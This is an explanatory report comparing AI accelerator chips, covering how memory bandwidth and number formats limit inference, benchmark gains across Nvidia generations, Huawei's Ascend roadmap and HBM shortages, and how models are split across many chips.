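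The cache must also be read for each token, and adding chips does not remove that need. Patel and Singh explain that attention remains limited by bandwidth at any batch size because users share the weights but each has a separate cache. For one user with a 128K conversation, an H200 has to read 113 GB per token instead of 70 GB, which lowers its maximum speed from 69 tokens a second to 43. If every user's conversation were that long, output could not exceed about 112 tokens a second per chip, however many users there were, because each token would require reading another 43 GB.

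AI models now routinely handle long conversations. SemiAnalysis built a test called AgentX from recorded sessions of AI coding agents, and its median input is 140,000 tokens. Nearly all of that text repeats what the agent sent in its previous request. If the cache from that request is still in memory, the chip can skip up to 99 per cent of the prefill. Otherwise, it has to fetch the cache from slower storage or redo the arithmetic, so a chip with too little memory can also run short of computing capacity.

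The weights of the largest models alone can exceed a server's memory. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up about 1.56 TB, according to AMD (2026), which fits it on eight of its MI355X chips. Eight H200s have 1.13 TB, so an operator would need a second server of eight. With H100s, the operator would need three servers. The links between servers are much slower than those inside each one.

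### Why the H20 was useful, and what the H200 added

One user who sends the 70-billion-weight model an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer waits about 21 seconds on either an H20 or an H100, because the H20's faster memory makes up for its slow arithmetic. The H20 takes 3.8 seconds to process the prompt and 17.5 seconds to generate the answer, while the H100 takes 0.6 seconds and 20.9 seconds.

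Even with many users, the H20 comes close to the H100. On peak figures, a server of eight H20s would deliver 88 per cent of the output of a server of eight H100s if each handled 425 conversations of 4,096 tokens. Each round of generation adds one token to every conversation and requires either server to read 640 GB of weights and caches. The H100s have enough bandwidth for 42 rounds a second, or about 17,800 tokens. The H20s have enough bandwidth for 50 rounds but enough arithmetic speed for only 37, or about 15,700 tokens. Shorter conversations would favour the H100s, because there would be less cache to read and so more arithmetic per byte.

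The H20 is weak at prefill. A 128K-token prompt needs at least 62 seconds of arithmetic on an H20, compared with at least nine on an H100. An operator with a mix of chips can run prefill and decode on different machines, and Huawei made two versions of the Ascend 950 with this split in mind.

Training, by contrast, is limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic, because developers train on large batches of text and the chip uses each weight it reads many thousands of times. At peak speed, the Llama 3 70B training run would take about a week on ten thousand H100s and nearly seven weeks on ten thousand H20s. The H20 therefore let Chinese companies serve models at close to the H100's rate but made training them far more expensive. The distinction isn't exact, because developers also use inference during training, for example to generate the answers from which a model learns by trial and error.

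The H200's memory is 76 per cent larger than the H100's and 43 per cent faster. On a single chip, the extra memory can increase throughput by far more than 76 per cent. The 70-billion-weight model fills most of the H100's memory, which leaves room for only seven users, who together get about 295 tokens a second. The H200 has room for 53 users, who together get about 1,800. In servers of eight chips, the weights take up a smaller share of the memory, and the H200's throughput is only about 1.5 times the H100's.

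*Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of memory by comparing 16 H200s with 16 H100s of a variant whose memory is about half as fast, at power limits from 200 to 700 watts. In a matrix multiplication test, the H100 was slightly faster at the same power limit, because the H200's memory draws more power and leaves less for arithmetic. The H200 was more efficient when the test mainly moved data. Replacing H100s with H200s therefore brings no gain in work that is almost purely arithmetic, and may slow it slightly if power is limited.

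### What a missing number format costs

*Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports that the tensor cores in Hopper chips, such as the H20 and H200, support no number format shorter than eight bits.

A chip without FP4 circuits can still use 4-bit weights. It reads them in compressed form, expands each one to a format it supports and then multiplies. This saves memory and speeds up decode, but the multiplication runs no faster. Patel and Singh describe methods that compress weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. One of these methods can compress a 175-billion-weight model in a few GPU-hours.

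To get faster arithmetic from FP4 circuits, developers also have to shorten the intermediate values that pass between layers, which is harder than shortening the weights. In models above roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few of these values are about 100 times larger than the rest, and a short format that covers a range wide enough to include them leaves little precision for the others. Nvidia's FP4 format, NVFP4, reduces the problem by giving every group of 16 numbers its own scale factor.

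A chip can store a model's weights in 4 bits without doing 4-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* first tested both chips this way on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-weight model that Moonshot releases in a 4-bit integer format. At 26 tokens a second per user, the B200 produced 1.70 times as much output as the H200. That is close to the 1.67 ratio of their memory bandwidths and well below the 2.3-fold difference in arithmetic speed. A later SemiAnalysis test at faster speeds found ratios of 1.93 at 45 tokens a second and 1.56 at 77, so the close match is partly luck.

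When the B200 switched to NVFP4, its peak output rose by another factor of 2.2, to 3,879 tokens a second per chip. But the software also began using four chips for each copy of the model instead of eight, which reduces the traffic between chips. The two effects can be separated at the lightest load, with four requests at a time. With eight chips in both cases, NVFP4 raised output per chip by only 19 per cent, from 447 to 532 tokens a second. Moving from eight chips to four raised it to 947. The roofline model predicts a small gain from NVFP4 at that load, because reading from memory limits speed and both formats use about four bits per weight. FP4 arithmetic should matter more in large batches, but SemiAnalysis did not run those with equal numbers of chips.

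A cleaner comparison uses one chip and changes only the format. On a B300 running Qwen 3.5, another Chinese open-weight model, FP4 gave 2.46 times the output of FP8 at 96 tokens a second per user and 2.28 times at 149, according to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · B300 · Precision comparison*. Those results lie between the twofold saving in bytes read and the threefold gain in arithmetic speed. A Hopper owner can get most of the saving in bytes read by compressing the weights, but none of the gain in arithmetic speed.

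FP4 seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, though there is little evidence. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) report in *InferenceX v2* that DeepSeek R1 scored only very slightly higher in FP8 than in FP4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Current models solve nearly all of these problems, so the test would not show a loss of accuracy on harder work. They also warn that developers often tune compressed models on popular tests, and that users may see worse results than the scores suggest.

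Rubin can work with weights that are compressed even further. Its tensor cores can read weights as 3-bit codes, look up each code in a table of eight FP8 values, and multiply in FP8. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, calculate that this would cut Kimi K3's weights from about 1,490 GB to 1,090 GB, so that they fit on four Rubin chips instead of six. Older chips can imitate this lookup in software, but they need extra steps to expand the weights.

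Storing weights in a compressed format helps little in training, because reading weights doesn't take up most of the time. A chip that lacks a number format gets none of that format's gain in arithmetic speed. A developer who can train in FP8 gets 6.3 times as much arithmetic from an H100 as from an A100, and half of the H100's arithmetic comes from the format alone.

### Measured gains between generations

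The best-known chip comparisons come from MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons. Chipmakers choose which systems, models and scenarios to enter, so The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* calls the April 2026 results only partially comparable. Scores also change as software improves, and Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software alone raised the output of its GB300 racks by up to 2.7 times between two successive rounds. Many differences between chip generations are no larger than that, so a comparison may depend heavily on when it was made.

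SemiAnalysis's open benchmark, InferenceX, runs the same models on many chips and records the output at a range of speeds per user. The table lists some of its results alongside the chips' specifications. "Weights read per second" combines a chip's bandwidth with the number of bits per weight, since a chip can read twice as many 4-bit weights as 8-bit ones in the same time. GB200 and GB300 are racks of 72 chips, B200-class and B300-class respectively.

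| Change | Model | Gain in arithmetic on paper | Gain in weights read per second on paper | Measured gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 to B200, both with 4-bit storage | Kimi K2.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| B300 in FP8 to B300 in FP4 | Qwen 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| GB200 to GB300, both in FP4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.5 | 1 | up to 2.8 |
| H100 in FP8 to GB300 in FP4 | DeepSeek R1 | 6.8 | 4.8 | up to 100 |

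The first two results agree with the roofline model. The third exceeds both specifications, probably because of memory capacity. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, the GB300's 50 per cent larger memory allowed a way of dividing the model that does not fit on the GB200.

Patel and colleagues measured the hundredfold result at 116 tokens a second per user, close to the fastest that the H100s could go. A system near its speed limit can serve only a few users at once, so the H100s' total output fell sharply and the ratio rose. In output per dollar, Blackwell's advantage over Hopper was 65-fold at 116 tokens a second but 9.7-fold at 40. Commercial providers of DeepSeek R1 typically served it at around 35, so the tenfold figure is more relevant for ordinary chat. An operator selling very fast responses would see a gap closer to the larger figure.

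Even the tenfold gap comes partly from the network connecting the chips. DeepSeek R1 contains many sub-networks, called experts, which operators spread over dozens of chips. All the chips in a 72-chip rack can exchange data over the fastest links, while a Hopper server has only eight chips on such links. Patel and colleagues compared GB200 racks with eight-chip B200 servers of the same generation. At 60 tokens a second per user, each chip in the rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as one in the server, but at 130 the advantage almost disappeared.

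The gaps are smaller for smaller models and simpler systems. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H100 FP8 on MiniMax-M2.5* reports that the B200 in FP4 delivered 4.0 times as much output per dollar as the H100 in FP8 at 22 tokens a second, and 8.2 times as much at 110. For GLM-5, SemiAnalysis splits a gain of up to 3.65 times per dollar over the H200 into a factor of about 1.2 from the new generation and 2.4 to 3.0 from NVFP4, so at equal precision the B200 barely justified its higher price. Similarly, on Kimi K2.5 the H200's cost per token was 0 to 20 per cent higher than the B200's when both chips used 4-bit storage, and nearly three times as high when the B200 used NVFP4.

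Long agent sessions widen the gap again. In AgentX, the B300 in FP4 gave 12 times the performance per dollar of the H100 on Qwen 3.5. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* notes that older chips can remain competitive per dollar when few requests run at once, but are not competitive at high output. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that the GB300 delivers up to 15 times Hopper's performance per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

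Early results for Rubin follow the same pattern. On DeepSeek R1 with short prompts, Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin had nearly twice the GB300's output per megawatt at up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times at 200. These figures come from tests by the cloud company CoreWeave on a pre-production rack. On long agent sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia measured up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt at 160 tokens a second. Rubin has only 2.6 times the B300's FP4 speed and 2.75 times its bandwidth, so most of a thirtyfold gain would have to come from the workload, the software and the choice of speed.

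Old chips can also look worse than they are when nobody has tuned software for them. Hopper struggles to serve Kimi K3 in AgentX. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes this partly to the model's size and partly to a lack of software tuned to run it on Hopper, whereas engineers spent years improving DeepSeek R1 on those chips. Western operators who can buy Blackwell have little reason to do this work, but a Chinese company whose best chips are H200s has much more.

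## How far behind are China's own chips, and is the distance shrinking?

Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips mostly turn to Huawei, by far the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. Its chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years, and in 2026 it will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The research firm IDC counted about four million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展*. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of them, Huawei 812,000 and other Chinese companies about 840,000.

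### Chips and output in 2026

Epoch AI compares single chips by their peak arithmetic speed, using the makers' specifications and roadmaps. Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches 2 PFLOPS in FP4 and Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5, so the gap in 2026 is about seven times. Epoch AI expected the gap to grow to 17.5 times in 2027, with Nvidia's Rubin at 35 PFLOPS and Huawei still at 2, because Huawei did not then plan to release a faster chip until the end of that year.

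Epoch AI measures the gap in years by finding when Nvidia sold a chip of similar speed. Huawei's Ascend 950 has half the FP8 speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so Huawei is about four years behind. On the roadmap that Epoch AI used, the Ascend 970 would come close to the B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 appeared.

The ratio of Nvidia's chip speed to Huawei's can grow while Huawei's lag in years stays the same, because speeds rise in jumps. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, is 2.6 times as fast as its B300 at FP4. The ratio peaks after Nvidia releases a new chip and falls when Huawei releases its own, so a forecast for a single year depends heavily on release dates.

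To measure total output, Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its FP8 speed by the H100's. A 950 counts as about 0.5. The older 910C has no FP8 circuits, so it is compared in FP16 and counts as about 0.8. Huawei does not publish production figures, so Epoch AI estimates them from the memory each version needs. The last column of the table is calculated from the chips' speeds.

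| Chip | Where the memory comes from | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, possibly Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled, plus some smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 350,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei's chips add up to 1.5 million, or about 880,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's rounding. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly four times as many chips, which are on average six to seven times as fast, for about 25 times Huawei's total computing power.

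Some of Epoch AI's inputs are guesses. It estimates the amount of smuggled memory from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. But smuggled memory accounts for a small part of the total, and the Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the company produces only 6 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

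*China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire published with the Council on Foreign Relations after the H200 decision of December 2025, similarly puts the gap between the best chips at five times, rising to 17 times in 2027. Even on production assumptions he considered very aggressive, Huawei's output would be 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. His aggressive figure for 2025 was 800,000 chips, twice the highest public estimate he had found, and IDC's later count shows it was about right. For 2026, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is midway between his median case of one million and his aggressive case of two million. His median case was therefore too low, but the share he calculated for 2026 holds up. Both estimates of a 17-fold gap compare the same two companies' roadmaps, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

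Peak speeds also understate how far Huawei is behind. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C achieves 60 per cent of the H100's performance in practice, compared with about 80 per cent on paper.

### Why the chips are slower

A chip's speed depends largely on its number of transistors, which equals their density times the silicon area. Huawei has both lower transistor density and less silicon area.

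SMIC prints its circuits with older lithography machines that use longer-wavelength light. To draw finer patterns than one exposure allows, it exposes the same layer several times. Every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, and the TSMC process behind Rubin fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should be about 20 per cent denser. TSMC plans to reach a 1.6-nanometre-class process by 2028 and a 1.4-nanometre-class one by 2029, so Epoch AI expects it to keep a roughly twofold advantage in density.

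Area is limited by defects. They land at random on the wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its dies, and the share of dies that escape them falls exponentially with die size:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

In Epoch AI's example, if 70 per cent of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. Huawei shrank its dies from two of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950. By the same formula and at the same defect rate, 18 per cent of the larger dies would work, compared with 35 per cent of the smaller ones. Since a wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, it would produce over three times as many good ones.

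The 70 per cent figure is only an illustration, but real yields seem poor. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives reported yields of under 50 per cent for SMIC's 7-nanometre process and 90 per cent for TSMC's.

Blackwell's two dies are close to the maximum size, about twice as large as the 950's. If Rubin's are as large, it has about twice the silicon of a 950 at twice the density, so about four times as many transistors. Rubin does arithmetic 17.5 times as fast. The extra transistors would leave a more than fourfold difference unexplained, which must come from the chip's design, clock speed and power draw.

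Huawei can recover some of the loss by putting more silicon into each package. It originally planned to double the speed of its chips with each generation, which meant a fourfold gain from the 950 to the 970. If the new process adds 20 per cent, the remaining 3.3-fold gain has to come mainly from larger dies or more of them. But large packages have more parts that can fail, and one failure can waste several good dies and memory stacks. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. TSMC's largest package will grow from 5.5 times the maximum die area in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

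### Why the Ascend 950 comes in two versions

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output more than SMIC's low yields do. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or finer by the end of 2025 and 60,000 a year later. Huawei would need at most 20,000 of those to make millions of Ascend dies a month. They calculated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every die, but that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. They also noted that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

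CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produces ordinary memory in large quantities. To make HBM, it has to run thousands of vertical connections through thin memory dies and stack the dies eight or twelve high, which requires different equipment and much practice. Until CXMT can do this at scale, Huawei depends on stockpiled foreign HBM. Samsung alone sent seven million HBM stacks to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

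This shortage explains why the 950 comes in two versions, which have the same processor dies but different memory. The 950DT, for training and decode, has a memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s, while the 950PR, for prefill, has 1.6 TB/s. Huawei describes both memories as its own kinds of HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, which is used in phones and laptops, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor to be HBM.

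The 950PR's slower memory has little effect on prefill speed. The chip needs to do 625 FP8 operations per byte read from memory to keep its compute units busy, only slightly more than the H100, and processing a long prompt involves far more than that. The 950DT needs only 250, so it suits decode better. Huawei can therefore save its scarce HBM for decode.

Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, half of them 950PRs. Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei would make fewer than one million without more foreign HBM, and had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models.

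HBM remains very scarce. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reports that Huawei raised the 950DT's quoted price by 20 to 50 per cent within two months in 2026, and that Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market.

### A shrinking gap in memory and a growing one in speed

How much could Huawei make with Chinese HBM alone? Epoch AI treats the gap in total output as a product of two ratios:

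gap in output = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte

Usable HBM is what remains after losses in making the memory and attaching it to the chips. The table shows Nvidia's advantage over the Ascend chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
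| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The gap in memory shrinks because CXMT is starting from almost nothing. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of this memory will fall from 75 per cent to 65 per cent by 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

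Nvidia's chips provide more computing power per gigabyte of memory than Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's main product in 2028, Rubin Ultra, to combine 38 PFLOPS in FP4 with 256 GB of memory. Huawei's Ascend 960 combines 4 PFLOPS with 288 GB. The growing gap between individual chips offsets much of Huawei's gain from its larger memory supply, but the gap in total computing power still halves.

Huawei starts from a better position in bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs sold in 2026 have 96 GB of memory but keep the full 4 TB/s of bandwidth, or 42 GB/s per gigabyte. The B300 has 28 GB/s per gigabyte and Rubin has 76, so Nvidia's mix of the two is about level with Huawei's chips. By 2028 Huawei would ship 3.2 per cent as much bandwidth as Nvidia but only about 1 per cent as much arithmetic speed, so its output would be more useful for decode than the headline figures suggest.

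The absolute gap in output also grows even as the ratio falls. Nvidia's annual output rises from 23 million H100-equivalents to nearly 100 million over the two years, while Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from about 120,000 to just under one million.

The 200-fold figure for 2026 depends heavily on Epoch AI's assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each forecast rate only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM by three-quarters. The calculation also leaves out the 950PR. If that chip's memory is Chinese, domestic parts would support about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and the gap would be closer to 46-fold. The finding that the gap halves by 2028 therefore applies only to chips with HBM.

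CXMT may also be slower than forecast. 陳 reports in *這回不卡EUV！彭博：中企國產AI晶片預算佔比升至46%* that CXMT's HBM capacity was still about 5,000 wafers a month in 2026. The company had just delivered samples of HBM3, the generation the H100 uses, and expected small-scale trial production at the end of the year. If so, even Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips from Chinese HBM in 2026 may be too high.

Smuggling could add to the supply of HBM but would not close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, Huawei's output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

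### Huawei's new dates

Huawei has since moved its next chips forward. In September 2025, it planned to release the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei unveils three year AI chip roadmap as Nvidia faces setbacks* (2025). A year later, Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) announced that the 960DT, the decode and training version, would be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early. The prefill version, the 960PR, is to follow in the third quarter, one quarter early. The 970 and 980 are planned for 2028 and 2029.

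The specifications in the next table come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Huawei's announcement supports the FP8 figure for the 960, since it describes a 4,096-chip system that delivers 8,000 PFLOPS, or about 2 PFLOPS per chip. The last two columns compare each chip with Nvidia's Rubin, released in 2026. The figures for the 980 are preliminary.

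| Chip | Planned date | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Rubin's advantage in FP8 | Rubin's advantage in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1.0 | 2 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Ascend 960PR | mid-2027 | 2.0 | 8 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

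If Huawei keeps to this schedule, the forecasts of a 17-fold gap in 2027 are out of date. The gap to Rubin would be about ninefold for the first part of the year, and about fourfold in FP4 once the 960PR arrives.

Whether the lag in years has shrunk depends on the number format. In FP4 it is about three years. Huawei's 960PR nearly matches Nvidia's B200 of 2024, the 970 slightly exceeds the B300 of 2025, and the 980 comes close to Rubin. The lag is longer in FP8, where the 960 only equals the H100 of 2022 and the 970 is still slower than the B200. Huawei's FP4 figures are better because, starting with the 960PR, its chips run FP4 four times as fast as FP8, instead of the usual two. That speeds up models that run in FP4 but not training in FP8.

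Releasing the 960DT earlier may not raise the total computing power Huawei produces either. The chip has twice the speed of the 950DT and, at 288 GB, twice the memory of the larger 950DT, so each gigabyte of HBM supports the same amount of arithmetic in both. As long as HBM supply limits production, Huawei would make fewer, faster chips. The 960PR could add more, because its low bandwidth suggests that it again uses the slower, more plentiful memory.

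The new dates also don't show how many chips Huawei will deliver. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT only in 2027, when that chip's successor should already be on sale. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* quotes Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, as saying in the same week that the company lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand.

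### Stacking logic

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack transistors using a technique it calls LogicFolding. The factory makes two processor dies with its existing process and bonds them face to face, joining tiny copper pads on each. The circuits then work as one chip that occupies half the area. By 2031, Huawei wants to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre-class process with 5-nanometre-class transistors.

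Stacking also shortens the wires. A signal that would have crossed the whole die can pass straight up to the other layer, which allows a higher clock speed or lower power. Memory could also be stacked on the processor. Data normally enters a die along its edges, so larger dies are harder to supply with data, because doubling a die's width quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edges. Bonding memory to the face of the die avoids that problem, because the number of connections can grow with the area. Barrientos notes in *Huawei Says It Can Beat Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron* that Huawei is due to present an HBM design with bonded layers in February 2027. The conference programme does not list its speed, capacity or yield.

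Huawei is trying the method on phone chips first. He Tingbo, who runs its semiconductor business, announced the first one in May 2026, according to Jiemian's *Huawei executive introduces "Tau Law" at semiconductor forum in Shanghai*. Huawei reports 54 per cent higher transistor density, 41 per cent lower power and a 13 per cent higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI points out that Huawei measured the power saving at a lower voltage and clock speed, so the chip does not achieve the last two gains at the same time.

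An AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip. A phone chip uses about 10 watts and an Ascend uses hundreds, and heat from the inner layer has to escape through the outer one. Stacking also lowers yield, because both dies in a pair have to work. If 70 per cent of small phone dies work, about half of all pairs have two good dies. For dies of 800 square millimetres, the share is between 1 and 2 per cent. A factory can avoid much of that loss by testing dies before bonding them, but it then has to place them one by one instead of joining whole wafers.

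Huawei has access to most of the equipment for stacking dies. Epoch AI finds that US rules do not cover the machines that align and bond the dies, but they restrict some tools for making the vertical connections that a stack of three or more layers needs. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter.

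Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to release an Ascend chip with stacked dies before 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class process. Two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million on the process that the Ascend 970 will probably use. The density gap would grow from twofold to nearly fourfold.

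Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist, Liao Heng, thinks that Nvidia's approach will reach its limits before Huawei's does. In an interview reported in The Business Times' *Nvidia will soon face a chip limit, warns Huawei's top scientist*, he argued that companies cannot keep adding larger processors and more HBM, and that progress will collapse once they reach the physical limit. Such a limit would help Huawei catch up, but it would have to arrive soon to matter this decade. Both companies can also use stacking, and Nvidia can use denser layers.

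### Do restrictions speed up the substitutes?

Chinese chips were catching up until 2025. Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI that July, found that the gap in 16-bit speed had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. Memory bandwidth had grown by 24 per cent a year on Chinese chips since 2017 and by 13 per cent on other chips. They wrote that Chinese chips could reach parity in bandwidth in the next generation if those rates continued, but warned that the HBM controls stood in the way.

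Huawei's chips have fallen further behind Nvidia's in memory bandwidth. In 2025, Nvidia's B200 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's 910C, and Nvidia's Rubin now has 5.5 times that of the 950DT. Huawei's 960DT would narrow the gap to 2.3 times, roughly what it was in 2025.

The earlier progress also depended on foreign factories. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, and its total processing performance is lower than the 910C's. The trend up to 2025 is therefore better evidence of Huawei's design skill than of what Chinese factories can make.

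Critics argue that the restrictions create the competitor they are meant to prevent. Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison with British textile machinery supports this argument. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market, and few developers had a reason to accept a weaker chip with worse software. The restrictions sent customers to Huawei, and their money pays for factories and research.

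Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, which also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of a $67 billion Chinese market by 2030. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey that 陳 describes, Chinese companies planned to raise the domestic share of their AI chip budgets from about 30 to 46 per cent within a year. Experts quoted there attribute the change more to the loss of the H20 than to government policy. Huawei also bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but by 2024 it was the world's fourth-largest buyer, spending $7.3 billion.

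But these figures measure China's self-sufficiency, which can rise even as its chips fall further behind Nvidia's. Some of the investment would probably have happened anyway, since the government had already identified hardware as a weakness in a 2017 plan. Extra orders also don't increase output while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is short. 陳 gives estimates of demand for 4.2 million Chinese AI chips in 2026 and a supply of 2.6 million, with HBM accounting for most of the shortfall.

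The argument is therefore much stronger against controls on finished chips than against controls on memory and equipment. Blocking Nvidia's sales sends money to Huawei, while blocking HBM limits how many chips Huawei can make with it. The difference between 300,000 and five million 910Cs in Patel and colleagues' calculation gives an idea of the size of that limit. Memory controls also encourage substitutes, as the 950PR shows, but so far the substitute is slower and suits only part of the work.

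Huawei could make far more AI chips if Chinese companies learn to produce HBM in large quantities. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China processes two million memory wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, more than ten times its projected 2028 output with Chinese HBM, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Huawei's newer specifications barely affect that estimate. Huawei now plans an FP4 speed of 28 PFLOPS for the 980, compared with the 16 that Epoch AI assumed, but H100-equivalents depend on FP8 speed. At the usual two-to-one ratio, Epoch AI's assumption implies 8 PFLOPS in FP8, slightly more than the 7.2 that Huawei plans.

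## Can many weaker chips stand in for fewer strong ones?

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, launched in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, each about a third as fast as one of the 72 Blackwell chips in Nvidia's rack. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that the full system reaches 300 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 180 for Nvidia's rack, but draws about four times the power. Developers can use less of that speed when the chips have to stop more often to exchange data.

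### Splitting a model across chips

Developers can divide a model's work in four ways, and large systems usually combine several of them.

| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model and a share of the examples | In training, corrections to every weight, once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | Each token's intermediate values, when they pass to the next chip's layers |
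| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, usually twice in every layer |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's experts | Each token's intermediate values, sent to the chosen experts and back |

Pipeline parallelism, which places different layers of a model on different chips, moves little data between them. In DeepSeek R1, the values passed from one layer to the next take up 14 KB per token. However, chips with later layers must wait for the first results, and chips with earlier layers run out of work first. If eight chips in a row process 32 batches, each is idle for 7 of the 39 steps, or 18 per cent of the time.

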